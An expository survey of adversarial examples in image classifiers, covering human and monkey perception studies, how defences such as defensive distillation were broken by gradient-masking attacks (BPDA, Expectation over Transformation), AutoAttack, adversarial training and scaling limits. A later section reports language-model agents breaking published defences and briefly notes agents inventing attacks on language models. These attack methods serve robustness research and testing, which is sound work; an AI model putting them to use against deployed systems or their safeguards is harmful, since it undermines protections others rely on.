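Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants, most of whom had to guess the label that a machine had given to an image. In the first experiment, people saw patterns that a network had confidently assigned to familiar classes, and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

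Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to counting how many people beat chance. In an experiment with 48 images and 48 possible labels, Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of people agreed with the network at above-chance rates. But someone who matched the network on only 2 of the 48 images counted as agreeing, and by this measure about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree too. None of the 335 people in the two versions of that experiment matched the network on even half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement:

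| Images | Labels to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that resemble no object | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated 3D objects with altered textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is still above chance in every row, but people may be making educated guesses. One network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is easy to pick when the other labels are random. Dujmović and colleagues chose ten of the patterns and replaced the random alternatives with labels that also fitted, such as "table lamp" and "lighter". Agreement fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. When they generated new images resembling television static, people agreed with the networks no more often than chance.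 People therefore recognise some of the colours and shapes that a network responds to, but these are seldom enough to identify the class it chose.

Unlike the other images in the table, the patterns are not strictly adversarial examples. The patches on the photographs sometimes looked like miniature versions of the target class, so the high agreement there is less surprising. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the famous panda picture, and suggest that the eye may be unable to resolve such small changes. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, since networks also make mistakes after visible changes to an object's colour or pose.

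### Small changes and unlimited time

The best evidence for a bias comes from experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, who used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most informative version, with 389 participants, the photograph did not show that class. For example, both copies might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants picked the more cat-like omelette in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others.

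Asking both questions about the same pair rules out several simpler explanations. If one copy were just sharper or more distorted, people might prefer it, but they would have no reason to switch when the question changed. They did switch, but averaged over all perturbation sizes, they chose the predicted copy only about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At 2 levels, half the usual ImageNet limit, they chose it 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

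The perturbation changes what the network calls the image, but people still see an omelette and have to answer an odd question about it. With both copies on the screen, they could also look for faint traces of fur and answer on that basis. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even with perturbations of 16 levels. The experiments therefore support the claim that perturbations bias people's forced choices, but not that they make people misidentify images.

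The bias suggests that some of what networks respond to in these perturbations also means something to people. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations can carry real information about the class. But the overlap may be larger here than for an ordinary attack, because Veerabadran and colleagues used six networks together and made the perturbations work after rotation, resizing and shifting. This excludes many quirks of a single network. In a direct comparison, people chose perturbations from vision transformers more often than those from convolutional networks, and the transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

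### Changes that turn a dog into something else

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects by using adversarially trained networks to generate the perturbations. They showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinarily trained network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

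An L2 budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, and random noise with a norm of 30 doesn't stop people from recognising an object. But the budget is about five times the maximum L2 norm of 6.1 possible under the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 30, spread evenly, changes every value by about 20 levels.

Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an L2 budget above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in a picture of the target object. Gaziv and colleagues compared their method with blending in a real photograph of the target category, which had no effect within the budget. This comparison doesn't answer the objection, because blending spreads the change over the whole image, while pasting concentrates it in one place.

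This raises a problem of definition, because an adversarial example has to keep its true class, and the true class of a photograph can only be judged by what people see. If most people report a bird when they look at an altered photo of a dog, it may now be a picture of a bird, and a network that classifies it as a bird would be right. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the judgement of people with unlimited time as the truth, but that wouldn't work for an attack meant to fool those people. A later section describes a human test by Bartoldson and colleagues that bears on the problem.

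Gaziv and colleagues also tested their perturbations on a second adversarially trained network. The perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted that network, so the difference in susceptibility to perturbations of this kind is one of degree.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

People's answers show only the end result of visual processing. Guo and colleagues instead recorded neural responses at 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They built a model of these sites from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, used it to find perturbations that should change each site's response, and showed the altered images to the monkey. They then retrained the model on the recorded responses and repeated the process over six days.

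To compare neurons with a network's units, they divided the change in response by how much that response normally varies between photographs. By this measure, the monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The monkey's measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because the attacks on its neurons relied on an imperfect model of them, while the attacks on the networks used their actual weights.

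Each site responded more to some categories than others. On average, an L2 change of about 4 was enough to make an image from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred category. With a change of 10, the altered images produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category, although they usually didn't look like anything from that category.

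To explain why perception seems stable when its components are this sensitive, Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than it appears, or that the brain corrects the errors by combining many neurons. They attacked one site at a time, and changing a single site's response may have little effect on what the monkey recognises. The comparison with networks has the same limitation, since a single unit's robustness can differ from that of the whole classifier.

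### The attack that nobody can run on a person

PGD follows the gradient of the network under attack. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so the people in these experiments saw only perturbations made on networks. Such transfer attacks can make networks look robust too. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network, for example, lost very little accuracy to perturbations made on an ordinarily trained copy, but nearly half its accuracy to PGD with direct access to its weights.

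Gaziv and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who resisted perturbations generated using an ordinary network but not those generated using a robust one. Testing only the ordinary network's perturbations would have suggested that people are nearly immune, so better models of human vision might reveal further weaknesses.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, which Veerabadran and colleagues mention. Ford and colleagues argue that if a classifier makes errors on noisy versions of an image, it also makes errors on images close to the original. This argument applies to any fixed way of classifying images, and people do misclassify noisy pictures. But it doesn't apply directly to people, because their answers to the same image can vary and some of their mistakes are lapses of attention.

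Pal and colleagues' appeal to human vision is therefore weaker than it looks. People's resistance to perturbations made using ordinary networks shows that recognition doesn't have to depend on the patterns those networks use, but not that a person's judgement would survive the worst perturbation within the same size limit.

An attacker could try to estimate the gradient from people's answers, but measuring it one pixel value at a time would take hundreds of thousands of queries per image. The busiest participants in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment completed 950 trials. Guo and colleagues propose a more practical method, in which an attacker fits a model to people's choices, attacks the model, shows people the results and refits the model. When they used this method on the monkey's neurons, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

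## Why did so many defences fail, and how are they tested now?

A defence has to withstand every perturbation in the budget, but a test can try only some of them. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 levels allows up to 17 values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, or about $10^{3780}$ altered images. If a search through a few thousand of them finds no mistake, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and many published figures fell when someone searched harder. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Often, the defence had made the gradient useless to an attacker but barely moved the decision boundary.

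### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early and promising defence, trains two networks of the same size, the second on the first one's outputs. During training, both divide their logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature, such as 100, makes the probabilities less extreme. The second network learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at that temperature, then classifies new images at $T = 1$. These softer labels were meant to prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots that attackers exploit. In the original tests, the attacks' success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%.

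Carlini and Wagner found that the attacks had failed for a numerical reason. A network that divides its logits by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With two classes, a gap of 4 between the logits gives the wrong class a probability of 1.8%, while a gap of 400 gives it about $10^{-174}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack stops.

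A gap of 400 looks like an enormous safety margin. But the decision boundary is where the two logits are equal, and multiplying both by 100 doesn't move it. When Carlini and Wagner gave Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser a penalty based on logits instead of probabilities, it worked again. (The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they corrected the scale, which they couldn't explain.)

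Their own attack succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation did increase the average L2 perturbation needed to reach a random target class, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The temperature was supposed to provide the protection, and in the original MNIST tests, raising it from 1 to 100 had cut the attack success rate from 91% to 0.5%. But it made no difference against the stronger attack, where its correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example was −0.05.

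### How a defence hides its gradient

Suppose a classifier uses a single pixel and labels an image "cat" if that pixel's value is at least 0.55. An image with the value 0.52 is 0.03 from the boundary. The defender now rounds every value to one decimal place before classifying it. All values from 0.45 up to but not including 0.55 become 0.5, so a tiny change to 0.52 has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. PGD has no direction to follow, but the boundary is still at 0.55, because that value rounds to 0.6 and still gets the label "cat".

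In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect and described three ways a defence can produce it. Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, which have no useful slope. Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that process the image in a long loop, which acts like an extremely deep network.

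"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence to get the prediction but computes the gradient with a smooth function in place of the step that breaks it. If a defence rounds pixel values, for example, the attacker still rounds them for the prediction but computes the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. When the classifier's score rises with a pixel's value, the attack raises that value until the label flips. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.

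Against defences that use randomness, the attacker computes the gradient for several random choices and follows the average, a method called Expectation over Transformation. For one defence that switched off neurons at random, averaging over ten random choices per step was enough. Against defences that process the image in a loop, the attacker sometimes needs a change of variable to search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. In other cases, the attacker can use BPDA to bypass the loop.

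### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences from papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table shows four of the six complete defeats, all within the perturbation budgets from the original papers.

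| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model moves the image towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

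The paper that proposed random resizing as a defence described an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient made that attack feasible, and it produced the attacker's chosen class every time.

Only two of the defences didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a related method kept 15% against perturbations about half as large. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training weakened it. The combination had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against a weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a strong one.

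### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a test is failing because of the gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack searches more thoroughly, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.
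- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The thermometer paper contained such a sign. Its white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, but perturbations made on a different, adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%.

A test that shows none of these signs can still miss adversarial examples, and a smooth search does not show that a network is robust. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on a small network that classifies pictures of clothes. Adversarially trained versions with quite different robust accuracies showed much the same rise in loss and steadiness of gradient direction. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished them better. These results come from one small architecture and one easy dataset.

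### Thirteen more, despite adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences faced such attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, they attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The group picked the defences to illustrate different strategies, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. However, all thirteen had passed peer review, and most had passed an adaptive test of some kind.

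Many of those tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised the wrong quantity. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack maximises the sum of the two models' losses. The attack can keep raising the sum by making the classifier more and more wrong while the detector still rejects the image, so even a perfect optimiser would fail. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, and designing a consistent one was the main step in most of their attacks.

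One of the thirteen defences keeps only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and, as the designers intended, the gradient at one point doesn't predict the gradient at nearby points. When a loss was hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes switched to attacks that use only the model's scores or labels.

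Their attacks used existing tools and were simpler than those in the defences' original papers, often just gradient descent on a better loss function. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A test with fixed settings can still set a minimum standard. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks on each model:

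- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR)
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses the model's scores but no gradients

For an image of class $y$, the DLR loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

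where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. If they are 1,000, 600 and 200, it is still −0.5. Inflated logits like those of a distilled network therefore don't hide the gradient from this attack.

The settings are the same for every dataset, model and norm, so a researcher testing a new defence can't weaken the attack by choosing a poor step size. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because different attacks often succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60% of images correctly classified but succeed on entirely separate groups, together they leave only 20%. Croce and Hein also found models on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

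The RobustBench leaderboard scores its entries with AutoAttack at the standard budgets given earlier. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 models. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced for each model, so a stronger attack can correct an entry later.

Croce and colleagues restrict which models can enter their benchmark. A model must have gradients that are generally nonzero, must always give the same output for the same image, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. They make the scores more trustworthy, because three of AutoAttack's four components need a usable gradient. But they exclude many of the defences hardest to test.

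Even for models that qualify, the choice of loss affects the result. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) compares different versions of APGD on the same adversarially trained networks. The table gives the remaining accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy loss | DLR loss | DLR loss, several target classes in turn |
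|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 44.1% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.4% | 32.5% | 31.3% |

Cross-entropy alone overstated robustness by 3 to 6 points, a small error compared with those of 2018, but one that could easily change the order of two similar models. The most thorough version took 32 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with under 5 for the others. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found a faster way to get nearly the same result. Their attack starts with cross-entropy, briefly pushes the image away from an unlikely class, and then switches to DLR. It reached 67.4% in under 5 minutes.

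### Ensembles, purification and detectors

Defences that randomise or pre-process the image still need to be tested with adaptive attacks, and recent cases have followed the earlier pattern. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a multi-scale ensemble, which combines predictions from several layers of a network for noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The defence resisted standard attacks, and perturbations made against it resembled the target class, which suggested that its gradients were meaningful. Zhang and colleagues re-tested it and found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions had masked the gradient. Standard adaptive techniques removed most of the apparent robustness.

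Purification tries to clean the image before classifying it. In the current form, the defender adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, a diffusion model removes the noise over many small steps, and an ordinary network classifies the result. This closely resembles PixelDefend, and its randomness and many steps are likely to give a naive attack a poor gradient. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that attacks designed with knowledge of the defence have lowered the robustness claimed for diffusion purification.

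The same paper tested two simpler defences, JPEG compression and added noise, on AI agents interpreting 60 web-shop pages. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, the agents' accuracy was about 40% with either one. Against an adaptive attacker, it fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. The samples are small, but these drops are far larger than the uncertainty.

Detectors leave the classifier as it is and try to reject altered images, so an attacker has to fool two models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that Carlini and Wagner still evaded all ten detection methods they examined in 2017. One way to evade a detector is to choose a real photograph from another class and perturb the image until its activations in an inner layer match the photograph's. A detector that looks for unusual activations then misses the altered image. Tramèr and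 colleagues used this technique against several of the thirteen defences they examined.

Some detectors fail even against attacks that take no account of them. Athalye and colleagues examined one that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. Against such an attack, it missed adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence. The detection results that critics of RobustBench cite may likewise hold only for the attacks tested.

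### Can language-model agents do the testing?

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, so few defences get one from anyone except their creators. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether agents (language models that can write and run code) could do this work. Carlini and colleagues started from more than 600,000 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 defences with public code. Most of the code didn't run even after hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 tidy ones from a self-study course.

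The agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It succeeds if its altered images reduce accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues had it work in four steps, and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, got through at each one:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
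| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came before any attack had begun. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. Other attempts failed because of problems like those Athalye and colleagues had described. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for a step that had none, using the sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. An agent's failure is therefore poor evidence that a defence is robust. Its success isn't conclusive either, since Carlini and colleagues may not have used the best settings for every defence.

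The version of the paper that appeared at a conference in July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, has higher scores:

| Agent | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The newer model was hardly better on the tidy code but broke more than twice as many real defences. These models are now more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. Agents have begun to invent attacks as well as apply known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing methods for attacking language models, and the paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

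## How robust can a classifier be made, and what can be proved about it?

Adversarial training held up best among the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018, and the leading models on RobustBench still use it. At the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, the best of these models still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under attack. Other methods can prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes a prediction, but the accuracy they can guarantee is much lower.

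### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. For each batch of images, the program holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to find perturbations that raise the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using the correct labels. Because the weights have changed, the program computes new perturbations the next time those images come up. As in Ilyas and colleagues' example with two input values, this makes the network rely less on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

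The inner attack greatly increases the compute needed for training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this compute in forward passes, each of which turns an image into logits. Computing the gradient for the weights takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so an ordinary training step takes three. A PGD step takes about two, one for the logits and one for the input gradient, so the usual ten steps take 20. With the loss function that most recent work uses, the total is 27, nine times the compute of an ordinary training step.

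### Balancing two kinds of error

That loss function is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from the observation that a network's errors under attack are of two kinds. Some images it gets wrong even without an attack, and others it gets right but too close to the decision boundary. If 7% of images are of the first kind and 20% of the second, robust accuracy is 73%. TRADES has one term for each kind:

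$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attack can move the predicted probabilities, regardless of the correct label. A larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on keeping those probabilities stable.

Raising $\beta$ doesn't always trade clean accuracy for robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10 with values of $\beta$ from 2 to 6. As $\beta$ rose, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with $\beta = 3$ and was 70.7% at $\beta = 6$. The best setting also depends on the architecture, since earlier work found that 5 was best for a convolutional network.

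### Why robust training needs more images

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. In their example, each class is a cloud of points around its own centre in $d$ dimensions, and a single labelled point is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Any learning method needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ points, up to a logarithmic factor, to learn a classifier that also resists L-infinity perturbations of a fixed size. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

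The classifier has to estimate the centres from the training points, so each of its weights is slightly off. On a new point, these small errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them all add up, as in the linear explanation. More data makes each error smaller.

Real networks show a related problem called robust overfitting. During adversarial training, robustness on test images gets worse even while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable, according to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They consider generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far. A diffusion model learns from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and then produces millions of new ones for the classifier to train on.

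Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the transformer and training length the same. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, a somewhat weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the best one. Transformers do poorly on small datasets, so the gain from generated images is probably smaller for convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues list a convolutional network with 84.6% clean and 55.3% robust accuracy without generated images. They also list a similar one that reached 92.4% and 67.3% after training on 20 million generated images, but it trained for twelve times as many epochs.

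It is puzzling that training on generated images helps so much, because the diffusion model that made them learned from the same photographs the classifier already had. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic generated images led to better classifiers. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism isn't the main reason, and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

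### How far would more computing go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much robustness larger networks and more generated images would bring. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images of varying quality, then fitted the resulting losses to a formula:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants ($\beta$ is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and it is lower for better images.

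With good generated images, the best way to use more computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate, so with 100 times the computation, each should grow roughly tenfold. By this measure, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.7%, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% with the same amount. The group's largest run, on 500 million images, set a new record of 73.7% robust accuracy, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

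The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

The ceiling estimate extrapolates far beyond the record run, which used on the order of $10^{21}$ operations, and it comes from one family of convolutional networks on one dataset. The finding that further progress takes far more compute is better supported, because the formula correctly predicted results for sets of generated images that the researchers had left out of the fit.

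### Testing people on the same images

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some perturbations changed what the picture shows. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. The three people also marked each of their answers as high or low confidence, and afterwards labelled the original images.

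On average, the people gave the expected label for about 64% of the altered images. Assuming they would also have correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 gave the expected label for 44% of the altered images, so its overall accuracy would be 85.3% under the same assumption.

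The researchers counted an altered image as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same class instead of the original one, and the picture often clearly showed that new class. In one example, people no longer saw the horse in a picture labelled "horse". The other invalid images were ambiguous. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

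Gaziv and colleagues had already altered photographs in ways that may have changed their true class, but with perturbations well above the usual limit. Here the same problem occurred within that limit, which is supposed to be small enough to preserve the label, so the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as mistakes.

The estimate of how often it happens is rough because the study had only three participants, all from the team that ran it. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so some were hard to label even before they were perturbed. As in the earlier studies of human vision, the perturbations targeted a network rather than the participants.

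The match between the two figures near 90% may also be partly a coincidence. The scaling formula describes a hypothetical network of unlimited size, while the images come from attacks on a network that reached 73.7%. Attacks on a more robust network might well produce a different set of invalid images, since the perturbations that fool robust networks tend to look more like the target class.

### Progress since 2024

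In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 and found that its newest model dated from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry is a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The table compares it with earlier and later results, all at 8/255. The first robust accuracy in the table was measured with 20 steps of PGD and the others with AutoAttack.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
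|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues' best | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| 2026 | ViT-B/2, a smaller one, with diffusion features | 95.1% | 72.0% |

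In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified a trained network without retraining it. They added a step before each activation function that replaces values close to their channel's average with the average itself. If a channel averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is a quarter of that deviation, every value from 1.75 to 2.25 becomes 2. They argue that such small variations carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them.

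This step has no slope near the average, much like the rounding defences of 2018, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks the gradient. In their tests, black-box attacks also did worse against the modified networks, and an adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy only slightly, so some of the gain is probably real. Still, the 75.3% was measured with AutoAttack, and the unmodified network's 73.7% is easier to trust.

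Wu and colleagues compare the 75.0% reached by their best model, the large transformer, with an older record of 71.1%, but Bartoldson and colleagues' result is only 1.3 points lower. Most of the improvement came from longer training, since the transformer reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000. Its clean accuracy is about 2 points higher than that of the convolutional networks.

Huang and colleagues used a diffusion model both to generate images and to guide their classifier's training. While the classifier trained on perturbed images, they pushed its internal activations to resemble the diffusion model's activations for the original images with a little noise added. This raised the smaller transformer's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1% and its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%.

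On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the best RobustBench entry has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. It is a transformer with MeanSparse, without which its robust accuracy was 59.6%. Huang and colleagues' method raised a smaller convolutional network's clean accuracy from 74.4% to 76.3% and its robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4%.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Papers on robust classifiers seldom report how accurate an ordinary one would be. Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 models on the leaderboard. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right 99.5% of the time, 5.9 points more than the most robust one. Where he could find figures for an ordinary network with an identical architecture, the robust versions were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include models dating back to 2018.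 Robust networks are also less confident when they are right. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that they typically give correct CIFAR-10 answers a probability of 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some of this loss is unavoidable. Their example has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak ones that each favour the correct label only slightly. Averaging enough weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them with a small perturbation. They proved that any classifier with an error rate of $e$ on unaltered inputs then has a robust accuracy of at most

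$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

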